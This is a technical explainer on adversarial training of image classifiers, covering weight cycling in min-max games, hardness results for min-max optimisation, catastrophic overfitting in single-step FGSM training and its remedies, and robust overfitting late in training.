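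The difference between these two cycles carries over to larger models. If the attack is exact, the loss is smooth and the steps are very small, Danskin's theorem implies that training follows the robust loss downhill. It can't return to earlier weights, because the robust loss was higher there. This argument fails for an inexact attack, because the resulting update direction need not be the gradient of any function of the weights. For instance, with two weights, the loss $w\cdot\delta$ and a Euclidean size limit, the exact attack points along $w$. An attack that returned a perturbation at right angles to $w$ would make the weights circle the origin, at least with very small steps. But that attack doesn't raise the loss, and one that was off by 45° would still make the weights spiral inwards.

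### Alternating best responses in a linear classifier

Larger cycles appear when the trainer also plays a full best response, fitting the weights completely to the current perturbations before the attacker moves again. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, analysed this procedure for a linear classifier with labels $y = \pm 1$. Given the label, the features are independent of each other, and feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$. The loss is

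$$\max(0,\; 1 - y\, w\cdot(x+\delta)) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2,$$

averaged over the data, where $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights.

A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon$, so that the attacker can move its two class means together or past each other, and robust otherwise. As in the logistic example of the first section, the worst perturbation is $-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. It does not depend on $x$, so the attacker shifts every point in a class by the same vector.

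Suppose a non-robust feature has a positive weight. The attacker moves its mean for class $+1$ from $\mu_i$ to $\mu_i - \varepsilon$, which is zero or negative. The feature then favours the wrong class or neither, so the refitted classifier gives it a zero or negative weight. If the weight is negative, the attacker shifts the feature the other way, and the next fit makes the weight zero or positive. Balcan and colleagues conclude that the squared distance between successive weight vectors is at least the sum of the squared weights on the non-robust features.

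This alone doesn't rule out convergence, because the weights on the non-robust features might shrink to zero. Balcan and colleagues construct data that prevents this. One feature equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise, and many further features each have a small positive mean $\mu_j$. If $\varepsilon > 2\mu_j$, the attack moves these means to $\mu_j - \varepsilon$, which is further from zero than $\mu_j$ was, so each weak feature becomes more informative but with its sign reversed. Together the weak features can then predict the label of the perturbed data better than the one robust feature does, so the classifier keeps using them. With bounded variances, enough weak features and a large enough $\lambda$, the weights provably never converge.

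### The equilibrium that training misses

The game nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Writing $U(\delta, w)$ for the average loss including the penalty, the pair $(\delta^*, w^*)$ is an equilibrium if

$$U(\delta, w^*) \le U(\delta^*, w^*) \le U(\delta^*, w) \quad \text{for all } \delta \text{ and } w.$$

It is a pure equilibrium because each player settles on one choice instead of randomising. (Here $\delta$ stands for a whole rule that assigns a perturbation to every example.)

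At the equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues construct, the attacker shifts the robust features by the full $\varepsilon$ but shifts each non-robust feature only enough to make its mean zero in both classes. The non-robust features then don't help the classifier, which gives them zero weight. Perturbing them differently wouldn't change the loss, so the attacker has no reason to change either. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has this same classifier. The attacker's perturbations can differ, because when an example is so far from the boundary that even the worst perturbation leaves its loss at zero, all allowed perturbations are equally good for the attacker.

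Adversarial training wouldn't stay at this equilibrium even if it started there, because the formula $-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ gives no perturbation for a feature with zero weight. On the data just described, the weak features would keep their original means, the next fit would use them again, and the sign flips would begin. At the equilibrium, many perturbations give the same loss, and most of them would cause the next fit to change the classifier.

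In a synthetic experiment, Balcan and colleagues used $p = 0.7$, about 2,000 weak features with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01, and $\varepsilon = 0.02$. With these values, the attack moves a weak feature's mean for class $+1$ to $-0.01$ when its weight is positive and to $+0.03$ when it is negative. The adversarially trained classifier labelled 100% of the unperturbed test data correctly and 0% under attack. Direct minimisation of the robust loss, which Balcan and colleagues call optimal adversarial training (OAT), gave 70% on both, as expected of a classifier that relies on the one robust feature. A classifier whose weak-feature weights had all flipped to negative could get at most about 70% of the unperturbed data right, so the 100% must come from a round in which positive weights dominated.

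### One gradient step instead of a full fit

Practical adversarial training takes one gradient step per batch and then computes new perturbations, so the weights never come close to a best response. In this linear game, whether training converges depends on whether the weights take a single step or move all the way to a best response. Danskin's theorem implies that, wherever no weight is zero, each step of adversarial training is a gradient descent step on the robust loss. That loss is convex here, so small steps bring the weights close to its minimum.

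Balcan and colleagues saw this when they trained a linear classifier on the MNIST digits 0 and 1. Training ran for 50 rounds, with five gradient steps on the weights in each round and $\varepsilon = 64/255$ (pixel values run from 0 to 1). After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 80% with OAT and 20% with adversarial training. The change in the weights from round to round fluctuated around 0.3 under adversarial training, almost three times the change under OAT. At $\varepsilon = 96/255$, robust accuracy stayed around 50% with OAT but was zero with adversarial training.

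When Balcan and colleagues took only one gradient step per round, the two methods performed about equally well. With two steps, the robust accuracy of adversarial training fell by 10%, and with three it fell by almost 20%. Danskin's theorem predicts the agreement at one step, though they call it surprising. Later steps in a round are harmful because they fit the weights to perturbations that are already out of date. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that the exact best responses in their proofs may not hold in practice. Their theorem is more relevant to procedures that store a set of adversarial examples and train on it for a long time.

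### What convexity and concavity guarantee

A loss is convex-concave if it is convex in the minimiser's variables and concave in the maximiser's. If both players also choose from closed, bounded, convex sets, the minimum over $\theta$ of the maximum over $\delta$ equals the maximum over $\delta$ of the minimum over $\theta$, so it doesn't matter who commits first. A pure equilibrium also exists, and some gradient-based methods can approximate it with an error that shrinks polynomially in the number of steps. Simultaneous gradient steps can still fail, as they do on the product game, which is convex-concave. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) notes that certain modified gradient methods converge quickly on such games, while plain gradient descent diverges or ends in a limit cycle.

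For a neural network, the loss is in general neither convex in $\theta$ nor concave in $\delta$. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives a small example of what can go wrong, using the loss $(\theta - \delta)^2$ with both variables between 0 and 1. This loss is convex in both variables. An attacker who moves second picks whichever of 0 and 1 is further from $\theta$, so the trainer does best with $\theta = 1/2$ and a loss of $1/4$. If the attacker moves first, the trainer copies $\delta$ and the loss is 0. No pure equilibrium exists, because the trainer can always lower the loss by matching $\delta$, and once they match, the attacker can raise it by moving away. Starting from $\theta = 0.3$, alternating best responses give $\delta = 1$, $\theta = 1$, $\delta = 0$, $\theta = 0$, and then repeat these four moves. If the attacker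 may randomise, there is an equilibrium in which the trainer plays $\theta = 1/2$ and the attacker chooses 0 and 1 with equal probability.

Adversarial training can work to some extent without an equilibrium. Its objective has the attacker move second, and the robust loss in this example is $\max(\theta, 1-\theta)^2$, which has a minimum at $\theta = 1/2$. Small gradient steps against an exact attacker reach this minimum and then fluctuate around it, but there is no pair $(\theta, \delta)$ at which both updates would stop.

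The updates can also cycle in nonlinear models without convexity and concavity. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) studied games in which each player's parameters pass through a nonlinear function before entering a bilinear game. From suitable starting points, gradient descent-ascent (descent for one player and ascent for the other) repeatedly circles the equilibrium without converging to it. The analysis is in continuous time, so smaller steps would not remove these cycles.

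### How hard is it to find a resting point?

An equilibrium may not exist, and Daskalakis and colleagues proved that deciding whether even an approximate min-max point exists is NP-hard. They then considered a weaker, local condition, in which neither player can move a short distance and improve the loss by more than a small tolerance. If the distance is short enough relative to the tolerance and the smoothness of the loss, a pair that meets this condition always exists. It corresponds to an approximate fixed point of gradient descent-ascent, where both updates nearly stop.

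Finding such a pair is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. The solution can be pictured as the far end of a path through an exponentially large graph. PPAD includes computing Nash equilibria in ordinary finite games, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for its hardest problems. Daskalakis and colleagues also proved, without relying on any conjecture, that an algorithm that can only query the loss and its gradient may need a number of queries exponential in the dimension. Finding an approximate local minimum of an ordinary loss takes only polynomially many.

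These hardness results did not cover adversarial training, because the proof uses a coupled constraint, which requires the minimiser's variables $x$ and the maximiser's variables $y$ to be close to each other. In adversarial training the size limit on $\delta$ is the same whatever the weights are, so the constraints are separate (the literature calls them product constraints). *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) gave a simpler proof using the loss $(x-y)\cdot F(x)$, where $F$ is a vector field for which a certain equilibrium problem is hard. As long as $x$ and $y$ are close, both players' gradients nearly reproduce $F$, and a resting point of the game solves the hard problem. The result holds even for losses that are quadratic in $x$ and linear in $y$. Such losses are concave in $y$, which makes the problem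 tractable under separate constraints, so the coupling was essential to the hardness.

Proving hardness without a joint constraint on $x$ and $y$ took until 2026. In a zero-sum game, if one player gains by imitating the other, the other gains by moving away, so the loss can't easily force $x$ and $y$ together. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) got around this in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* by building two PPAD-hard problems into one loss. At any resting point, either the variables correctly simulate a Boolean circuit, which solves the first problem, or some $x$ and $y$ are close together, which gives a solution to the second. This proves PPAD-hardness when every variable of both players ranges freely over $[0,1]$. A maximum-norm limit on $\delta$ has this form after rescaling.

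Several extensions followed within months. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves an exponential lower bound on queries for separate constraints, again without any conjecture. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that PPAD-hardness persists for quadratic losses in which each variable appears in at most three terms. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) proves that even when each player controls only one number, deterministic algorithms need a number of queries that grows at least as fast as one over the square root of the tolerance. It also proves that this case is hard for CLS, a subclass of PPAD that captures gradient descent on a smooth function.

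So the theorems now cover the separate limits of adversarial training, but they also require the weights to stay in a box, which training usually doesn't. They are worst-case results about specially constructed losses, and none of them shows that an image classifier's loss on real data is a hard instance.

A more basic reservation is that the trainer wants to minimise the robust loss, and a resting point need not do that. In the game $(\theta-\delta)^2$, the pair $\theta = \delta = 0.4$ is a resting point because both gradients are zero there. It is easy to find, but the robust loss at $\theta = 0.4$ is 0.36, compared with 0.25 at the best choice, $\theta = 1/2$. Pairing $\theta = 1/2$ with a worst-case perturbation does not give a resting point. Minimising the robust loss can also be hard, however, because finding the global maximum of a general smooth loss is intractable in the worst case.

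### Telling a cycle from gradient noise

Adversarial training often gives useful robustness despite all this, as the results of Mądry and colleagues show. A model can be useful without its weights converging, and a small cycle around a good solution would do little harm. Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that computational hardness explains why adversarial systems are difficult to train, including generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They may be right, but we can't use a worst-case theorem to diagnose a particular training run. Both networks in a generative adversarial network also keep their state from step to step, as in the orbiting version of the product game but not in standard adversarial training.

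Fluctuating weights are weak evidence of a cycle, because random batches also make weights fluctuate. In the MNIST experiment of Balcan and colleagues, OAT is a useful control because it used the same optimiser as adversarial training, so the extra movement under adversarial training probably comes from the outdated perturbations. But they measured only the distance between successive weights, which doesn't show whether the weights return to earlier values. A test for a two-round cycle would check whether the distance between the weights at rounds $t$ and $t+2$ is much smaller than the distance between those at $t$ and $t+1$.

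Training a network on the full data set with a deterministic attack would remove the randomness, so any remaining oscillation would be either a cycle driven by the attacker or overshooting from a large learning rate. Freezing the perturbations partway through would help distinguish the two. In the product game with a best-responding attacker, freezing $\delta$ stops the oscillation at once and $w$ moves steadily in one direction, whereas overshooting on an ordinary loss would continue.

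Lowering the learning rate is another test for cycling. It shrinks the fluctuations caused by gradient noise near a minimum and by overshooting, but an orbit like the one in the product game keeps its size and takes more steps per turn. One could also save the perturbations from each stage of training and test every later model on all of them. If training cycles, models should lose and regain resistance to the same perturbations at regular intervals, which gradient noise would not cause.

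## Why can robustness collapse suddenly when the perturbation is computed in one step?

Adversarial training can also fail without cycling. When it uses a single-step attack such as FGSM, the model's accuracy against multi-step attacks sometimes falls to near zero within one or a few epochs (passes through the training images). Its accuracy against FGSM stays high or even rises, so the training loss doesn't reveal the failure. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Wong, Rice and Kolter described it in 2020, in work that revived single-step training as an alternative to PGD that needs less computation. Most single-step methods can't recover once it has happened.

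### What happens in a training run

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, for example, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 16/255$ (pixel values run from 0 to 1). The attack was FGSM from a random starting point.

| Saved weights | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Against FGSM | Against ten-step PGD |
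|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust to PGD | 54.7% | 34.3% | 26.0% |
| End of training | 80.8% | 76.6% | 0.0% |

The network also became much better at labelling unperturbed images, as one would expect if the attack had stopped making the training images harder.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse more closely, using plain FGSM with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on the same dataset and type of network. Accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. In a rerun with weights saved every 25 batches, the fall took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds.

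Images became vulnerable at different times. Of the validation images that the network initially classified robustly, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image did. In these images, the correct class tended to have only a small lead over the next one. Images became vulnerable in a similar order in an independent run (rank correlation 0.48).

A weak multi-step attack can miss the collapse. Accuracy against PGD with three short steps rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network.

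### How FGSM loses track of the worst perturbation

FGSM treats the loss as linear in the input, so it is reliable only where the loss is nearly linear. The three invented losses below show the effect of curvature. Each is a function of $s$, which runs from 0 at the original image to 1 at the FGSM example along the straight line between them.

| Loss along the line | At the original image | At the FGSM example | Highest on the line |
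|---|---|---|---|
| $1 + s$ | 1 | 2 | 2, at $s = 1$ |
| $1 + 6s - 6s^2$ | 1 | 1 | 2.5, at $s = 0.5$ |
| $1 + 6s - 6.5s^2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 2.38, at $s \approx 0.46$ |

FGSM training evaluates the loss only at $s = 1$, so it favours the bent losses even though their maximum values are higher. PGD with steps of 0.25 would move from 0 to 0.25 to 0.5 on the second loss and stop at the peak, so PGD training would penalise that loss.

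The feedback between weights and perturbations then works as follows.

1. While the loss is nearly linear in the input, FGSM finds nearly the worst perturbation, and training lowers something close to the robust loss.
2. Each weight update lowers the loss at the FGSM example. It can do so by flattening the loss along the whole line or by bending it down near the end.
3. Once the loss bends, FGSM overshoots the maximum. The perturbed images are now easier than the worst ones, and the training loss is smaller than the robust loss.
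4. The peak between the two ends no longer contributes to the training loss, so later updates can raise it at no cost. As the bend grows, FGSM becomes a weaker attack, which leaves even more room for bending.

In a ReLU network, cross-entropy curves upwards between kinks, as explained in the section on Danskin's theorem, so the downward bend must come from the kinks.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, observed such a bend directly. They attacked a collapsed network that had trained with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, using FGSM steps of other lengths. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255, so a smaller perturbation in the same direction caused more errors. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has adapted to one step length.

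### Gradient alignment and abnormal adversarial examples

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed an influential measure of the bend in 2020. Gradient alignment compares the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point $x+u$ within the size limit:

$$\cos\left(\nabla_x \ell(\theta, x, y),\ \nabla_x \ell(\theta, x+u, y)\right).$$

If the loss is linear in the input, the gradient is the same everywhere and the cosine is 1. On the second invented loss, the slope is $+6$ at the original image and $-6$ at the FGSM example, so the gradients there point in opposite directions.

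Alignment falls during a collapse, but this correlation doesn't show that the fall causes the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, adds a penalty for misaligned gradients to the training loss, which tests whether keeping the loss close to linear prevents the collapse. The results depend on the setup. At $\varepsilon = 16/255$, all three GradAlign runs that Zhao and colleagues report ended with 0% accuracy against PGD. With a larger network and the same $\varepsilon$, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, report 26% accuracy against 50-step PGD. The penalty also takes a lot of computation, because its weight gradient involves second derivatives of the loss.

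The bending can be strong enough that the attack lowers the loss, as in the third row of the table. Lin, Yu and Liu call the resulting inputs abnormal adversarial examples and penalise them during training. These inputs become more common during a collapse, and because the attack lowers their loss, accuracy against FGSM can exceed accuracy on unperturbed images.

Abnormal examples may be more a consequence of the bend than its origin. In a run that Teymourian and colleagues tracked batch by batch, gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3775, and the accuracies against FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3825. The share of abnormal examples changed later than alignment did. Penalising these examples has had mixed results. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared 21 training methods and reported 47.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for this penalty combined with noisy starting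 points, against 47.8% for noisy starting points alone.

### Do the weights drift?

Every 100 batches, Pan saved the current weights and their exponential moving average, a running average that gives recent weights more influence. Between two checkpoints on either side of the collapse, accuracy against PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 to zero. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy against PGD throughout when Pan recomputed their batch-normalisation statistics, but performed at chance level when he didn't.

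These changes happen together, which doesn't show what causes what. Pan therefore moved the weights deliberately along the straight line from the average $\bar\theta$ to the current weights $\theta$:

$$\theta(a) = \bar\theta + a(\theta - \bar\theta), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

At each point he recomputed the training attack and measured the training loss and the accuracy against PGD, for six pairs of checkpoints from before the collapse and six from after it. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level on every line. On the six lines from after the collapse, accuracy against PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value.

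This is good evidence that the training loss barely distinguishes robust weights from collapsed ones. Pan also concludes that training barely pushes the weights along these lines and that they drift along them through gradient noise. That doesn't follow, because the line search recomputes the perturbations, so the loss can jump wherever a sign flip changes the FGSM examples. The weight gradient used in training doesn't include those jumps, so it could steadily push the weights along a line where the recomputed loss is flat because the jumps cancel the decrease between them.

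Pan's controls suggest that something like this happens with plain FGSM. His argument relies on the drift having no persistent bias, but he reports that this assumption fails for plain FGSM, which is where he ran the line searches.

The remedy replaces the current weights with the averaged weights whenever accuracy against PGD on validation images falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value. Pan applied this to a different training method, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on unperturbed and perturbed images. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% robust accuracy. With resets, none of four collapsed, and mean robust accuracy was 50.45%. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

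His controls test whether the reset itself prevents the collapse. On a seed that otherwise collapsed, one reset at a fixed epoch, with no detector, gave 49.99%. Changing the loss at detection instead of resetting the weights gave 7.05%. The timing of the reset also mattered. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the same seed ended at 7.94%.

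On plain FGSM, resets gave 38.34%, about what the averaged weights achieve without resets. The experiments therefore show that returning to robust weights can stop a collapse, but they don't establish why the weights stopped being robust.

### Do the perturbations act like a backdoor?

A backdoor trigger is a pattern that a model has learned to associate with a label regardless of the rest of the image. Zhao and colleagues propose that a collapsed network treats FGSM perturbations as weak triggers. This is possible because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. The network could then predict the label from the perturbation, but it could not do this against a different attack.

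Zhao and colleagues base some of their argument on similarity measurements. Before the collapse, the perturbations of different classes had distinct distributions, and afterwards these overlapped completely. They take this as a sign of a separate pathway for perturbations, but if the perturbations contained triggers that identify the class, we would expect the distributions to stay distinct. Perturbations within a class were also less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, whereas a shared trigger would, if anything, make them more alike. These results are correlations and can be interpreted in more than one way.

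Their interventions are stronger evidence. In the run from the start of this section, a penalty on the part of the perturbation shared within each class raised the final accuracy against PGD from 0% to 34%. (The penalty as printed depends on the weights through a sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it is unclear from the formula how the penalty changes them.) Another penalty targeted convolutional weights far from the average size in their layer. All three runs with it stayed stable and ended at 36%, while an ordinary penalty on squared weights did not prevent the collapse.

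Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned collapsed networks for one epoch on unperturbed images before resuming adversarial training. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the three runs with random-start FGSM ended with about 34% accuracy against PGD, though they warn that collapse tends to recur after such repairs. Like Pan's resets, this result shows that changing the weights can undo the collapse.

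A successful remedy doesn't by itself confirm the theory that inspired it. Penalties on nonlinearity in the loss, on class-specific perturbations and on unusually large weights have all prevented collapse in some settings, but each probably changes more than its target. The explanations may also be compatible, since a network that recognises the FGSM perturbation could lower its loss on the perturbed input and so make the loss nonlinear.

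### Random starting points

Random-start FGSM adds noise $u$ to the image, computes the gradient there and then takes the usual step. It finally cuts the total perturbation back to the size limit:

$$\delta = \Pi\left[u + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(\theta, x+u, y))\right].$$

If every pixel of $u$ is uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, each pixel of $\delta$ lies between zero and $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. Half of the pixels reach the limit and the rest spread evenly below it, so the average size is $0.75\varepsilon$. The network therefore trains on a different perturbed version of an image each time, which makes it harder to lower the loss at only a few points.

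However, the noise adds little variation to the distance travelled along the attack direction. Averaged over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is almost always within 0.02$\varepsilon$ of $0.75\varepsilon$. Random starts mostly shorten the step and scatter the endpoint sideways, so a network could still bend the loss at the new distance. This may be why random starts become unreliable as $\varepsilon$ grows.

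Even at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the evidence is inconsistent. For the same type of network trained on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM, Mehouachi and Jabari report 35.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, but 0% under 50-step PGD in another table. AutoAttack is normally the harder test, so the two figures are very unlikely to come from the same trained networks.

A later variant, N-FGSM, draws the noise from a wider range and doesn't clip the resulting perturbation to the limit. This restores the full average step and spreads the endpoints more widely, and N-FGSM has been more stable on CIFAR-10.

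### Curvature information

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, shortens the step when the loss bends. Write $g$ for the input gradient at the starting point, $v = \mathrm{sign}(g)$ for the attack direction and $H$ for the second derivatives of the loss in the input. A quadratic approximation gives

$$\ell(x + \alpha v) \approx \ell(x) + \alpha\|g\|_1 + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^\top H v.$$

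If $v^\top H v$ is negative, the loss peaks at $\alpha^* = \|g\|_1 / (-v^\top H v)$. Computing $H$ would be expensive, but a gradient $g'$ taken after a step of length $\alpha_0$ gives the same information, because $g' \approx g + \alpha_0 H v$. Substituting this yields

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v \cdot g' / \|g\|_1}.$$

On the second invented loss, with $\alpha_0 = 1$, the two gradients are $6$ and $-6$. The formula gives $\alpha^* = 1/(1+1) = 0.5$, which is exactly where the loss peaks. If the loss bends upwards, SORA uses the largest step it allows.

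Computing the gradient $g'$ takes almost no extra computation, because the backward pass for the weight update already reaches the network's first layer. SORA keeps a running average of the ratio $v \cdot g'/\|g\|_1$ over past batches and uses it for the next batch. Its step is therefore based on slightly older weights and different images, which is reasonable if the bend develops gradually and affects most images.

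In practice, SORA draws each pixel's step at random between zero and $\alpha^*$. The maximum for $\alpha^*$ is $2\varepsilon$ and $\alpha_0$ is fixed at 0.02, so at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, $\alpha^*$ reaches its maximum whenever the ratio exceeds about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, it stayed there for almost all of training. On PathMNIST, a set of small pathology images, SORA kept adjusting the step.

Removing parts of SORA on PathMNIST tests which of them cause its robustness. The full method reached 45.6% accuracy against ten-step PGD. Accuracy fell to 17.2% without the curvature-based choice of step, but was 45.4% without the random variation between pixels. In this experiment, nearly all the benefit came from the choice of step length, although Teymourian and colleagues emphasise varied perturbations as well as curvature.

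### Adaptive attack norms

Mehouachi and Jabari start from another weakness of FGSM. It moves every pixel equally, even if nearly all of the gradient is in a few pixels. Their participation ratio estimates how many of the $n$ pixels matter, and it also determines the angle between the gradient and its sign vector:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2, \qquad \cos(g, \mathrm{sign}(g)) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}}{n}}.$$

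For the gradient $(10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ the ratio is about 1.06, and the FGSM direction is 59° away from the gradient. Small changes in the last three entries could flip three of the perturbation's four signs while hardly changing the gradient.

Their attack replaces the maximum norm with an $\ell^p$ norm, for which a single step is

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

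With $p = 2$ the perturbation follows the gradient, and as $p$ grows it approaches FGSM. The method chooses $p$ separately for each image and lowers it when the gradient is concentrated, so pixels with tiny gradients move less.

The participation ratio drops sharply when collapse begins, but this is a correlation. To test causation, Mehouachi and Jabari combined their adaptive step with a noisy start and a penalty on changes in the network's output, then replaced only the step with FGSM. One of the three FGSM runs collapsed, and none of the three runs with the adaptive step did. This suggests that the step matters, though the sample is small.

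The comparison also can't show that gradient concentration is the reason, because lowering $p$ changes both the direction and the size of the perturbation. At $p = 32$, even a perfectly uniform gradient on CIFAR-10 moves each pixel by only $0.78\varepsilon$. A control would need an FGSM step shortened by the same amount.

Their theory also assumes that the loss becomes convex around each image during training. A convex loss that initially rises along the attack direction keeps rising, so the adversarial example would have a higher loss than the original image. An abnormal adversarial example has a lower loss, so the loss can't be convex along that direction. The assumption may hold during healthy training, but it fails in the situation the method is supposed to prevent.

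### Robust accuracy and cost under one protocol

Pan and Yao's benchmark makes these remedies easier to compare. It trains a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and tests the saved weights that did best against PGD on validation images. Mehouachi and Jabari, and also Pan, later evaluated their own methods under the same protocol. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack and CIFAR-10 training time relative to plain FGSM. The time for weight resets is estimated from the hours Pan reports.

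| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 1.00 |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.09% | 21.42% | 0.95 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 0.97 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 2.81 |
| LIET (removes label information during training) | 49.99% | 26.64% | 1.31 |
| Adaptive norm | 46.77% | 24.27% | 1.02 |
| Adaptive norm, noisy start and output penalty | 49.62% | 26.40% | 1.42 |
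| Output penalties and weight resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | about 1.9 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 3.52 |

At this $\varepsilon$, the best single-step methods come close to PGD on CIFAR-10 in roughly 40–55% of PGD's training time. No CIFAR-100 run triggered a weight reset, so the resets did not contribute to that result. PGD without weight averaging reached only 44.33% on CIFAR-10, but it is a poor comparison for methods that use averaging.

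Testing the best saved weights can hide a later collapse. With the adaptive norm alone, training on CIFAR-100 collapsed after the epoch whose weights were tested, so the 24.27% in the table doesn't mean the run was stable. Differences between seeds show some of the instability. On CIFAR-10, random-start FGSM had a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points across seeds, compared with 0.4 for N-FGSM.

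The benchmark doesn't include SORA, but Teymourian and colleagues compared it with other methods on less familiar datasets. On PathMNIST, a medical dataset, accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.5% for SORA, 1.9% for N-FGSM and 0.8% for GradAlign. Even SORA was 15 points behind ten-step PGD training, which gave 50.7%. On TissueMNIST, also a medical dataset, N-FGSM slightly outperformed SORA, with 48.2% against 47.1%, and ten-step PGD training gave 48.6%.

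## Why does robustness on new data fall late in training?

Training with a multi-step attack usually avoids the sudden collapse of single-step training, but late in training, robust accuracy on test images gradually falls even though the robust loss on training images is still decreasing. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this problem, called robust overfitting, in 2020. In one of their CIFAR-10 runs, which Tian reproduces, the learning rate dropped at epochs 100 and 150. By the end, the robust error was close to zero on the training images but 51.4% on the test images. Ordinary training also brings the training error close to zero, but its test error on CIFAR-10 is only about 4%.

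The late fall accounts for only part of that gap. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an 18-layer residual network whose accuracy against 20-step PGD peaked at 52.5% and ended at 46.2%, so even at its peak it misclassified 47.5% of the attacked test images. Between those two points, its accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 81.6% to 84.7%.

Robustness on new data can fall late in training even when the test attack is no stronger than the training attack. Tian trained and tested a network with the same three-step PGD attack, and the test error began to rise after the first drop in the learning rate.

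### Training on frozen perturbations

A high robust test error at a given point in training could come from the perturbed data at that point or from the path the network took to reach it. Tian and Mao separate these two possible causes by freezing the perturbation operator in an experiment on CIFAR-10.

1. Run adversarial training with ten-step PGD and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, and save the weights $\theta_t$ at epoch $t$.
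2. Use $Q_{\theta_t}$ to perturb every training image and every test image once.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the perturbed training images, starting from random weights. This is ordinary training, with no further attack.
4. Measure the new network's error on the perturbed test images.

The new network was trained on a fixed sample of the induced distribution. It reached zero training error in every case that Tian shows, but its test error depended strongly on which checkpoint supplied the perturbations.

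| Images used to train and test the new network | Test error |
|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 4.13% |
| Perturbed with the weights from epoch 0 | 6.06% |
| Perturbed with the weights from epoch 80 | 11.38% |
| Perturbed with the weights from epoch 200 | 24.89% |

No pixel in any of these data sets differs from the original by more than 8/255, yet training on the last set gives six times the error of training on the unperturbed images. With the epoch-200 perturbations, a large gap between training and test error opened around epoch 20 of the new run and hardly changed afterwards, so the new network isn't simply repeating the original network's late decline.

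Tian's figures are not fully consistent. In a version with five random seeds, the error rose from 3.6% for epoch 80 to 27.68% for epoch 120, and the thesis doesn't explain why 3.6% is so far below 11.38%. The increase is large in both versions, and in the second it occurs around the first drop in the learning rate. An error below the 4.13% for unperturbed images is possible because PGD perturbations, like those of FGSM, can carry information about the correct label.

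Other data sets follow the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, the error rose from 19% to 48.99% between the same two checkpoints. On a ten-class version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, robust overfitting began earlier, and the error rose from 21.65% at epoch 20 to 38.52% at epoch 60. On MNIST, there was no robust overfitting, and the error stayed small throughout. Tian and Mao also varied weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every update. On CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay reduced both the robust generalisation gap and the new network's error.

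### What the frozen experiment can show

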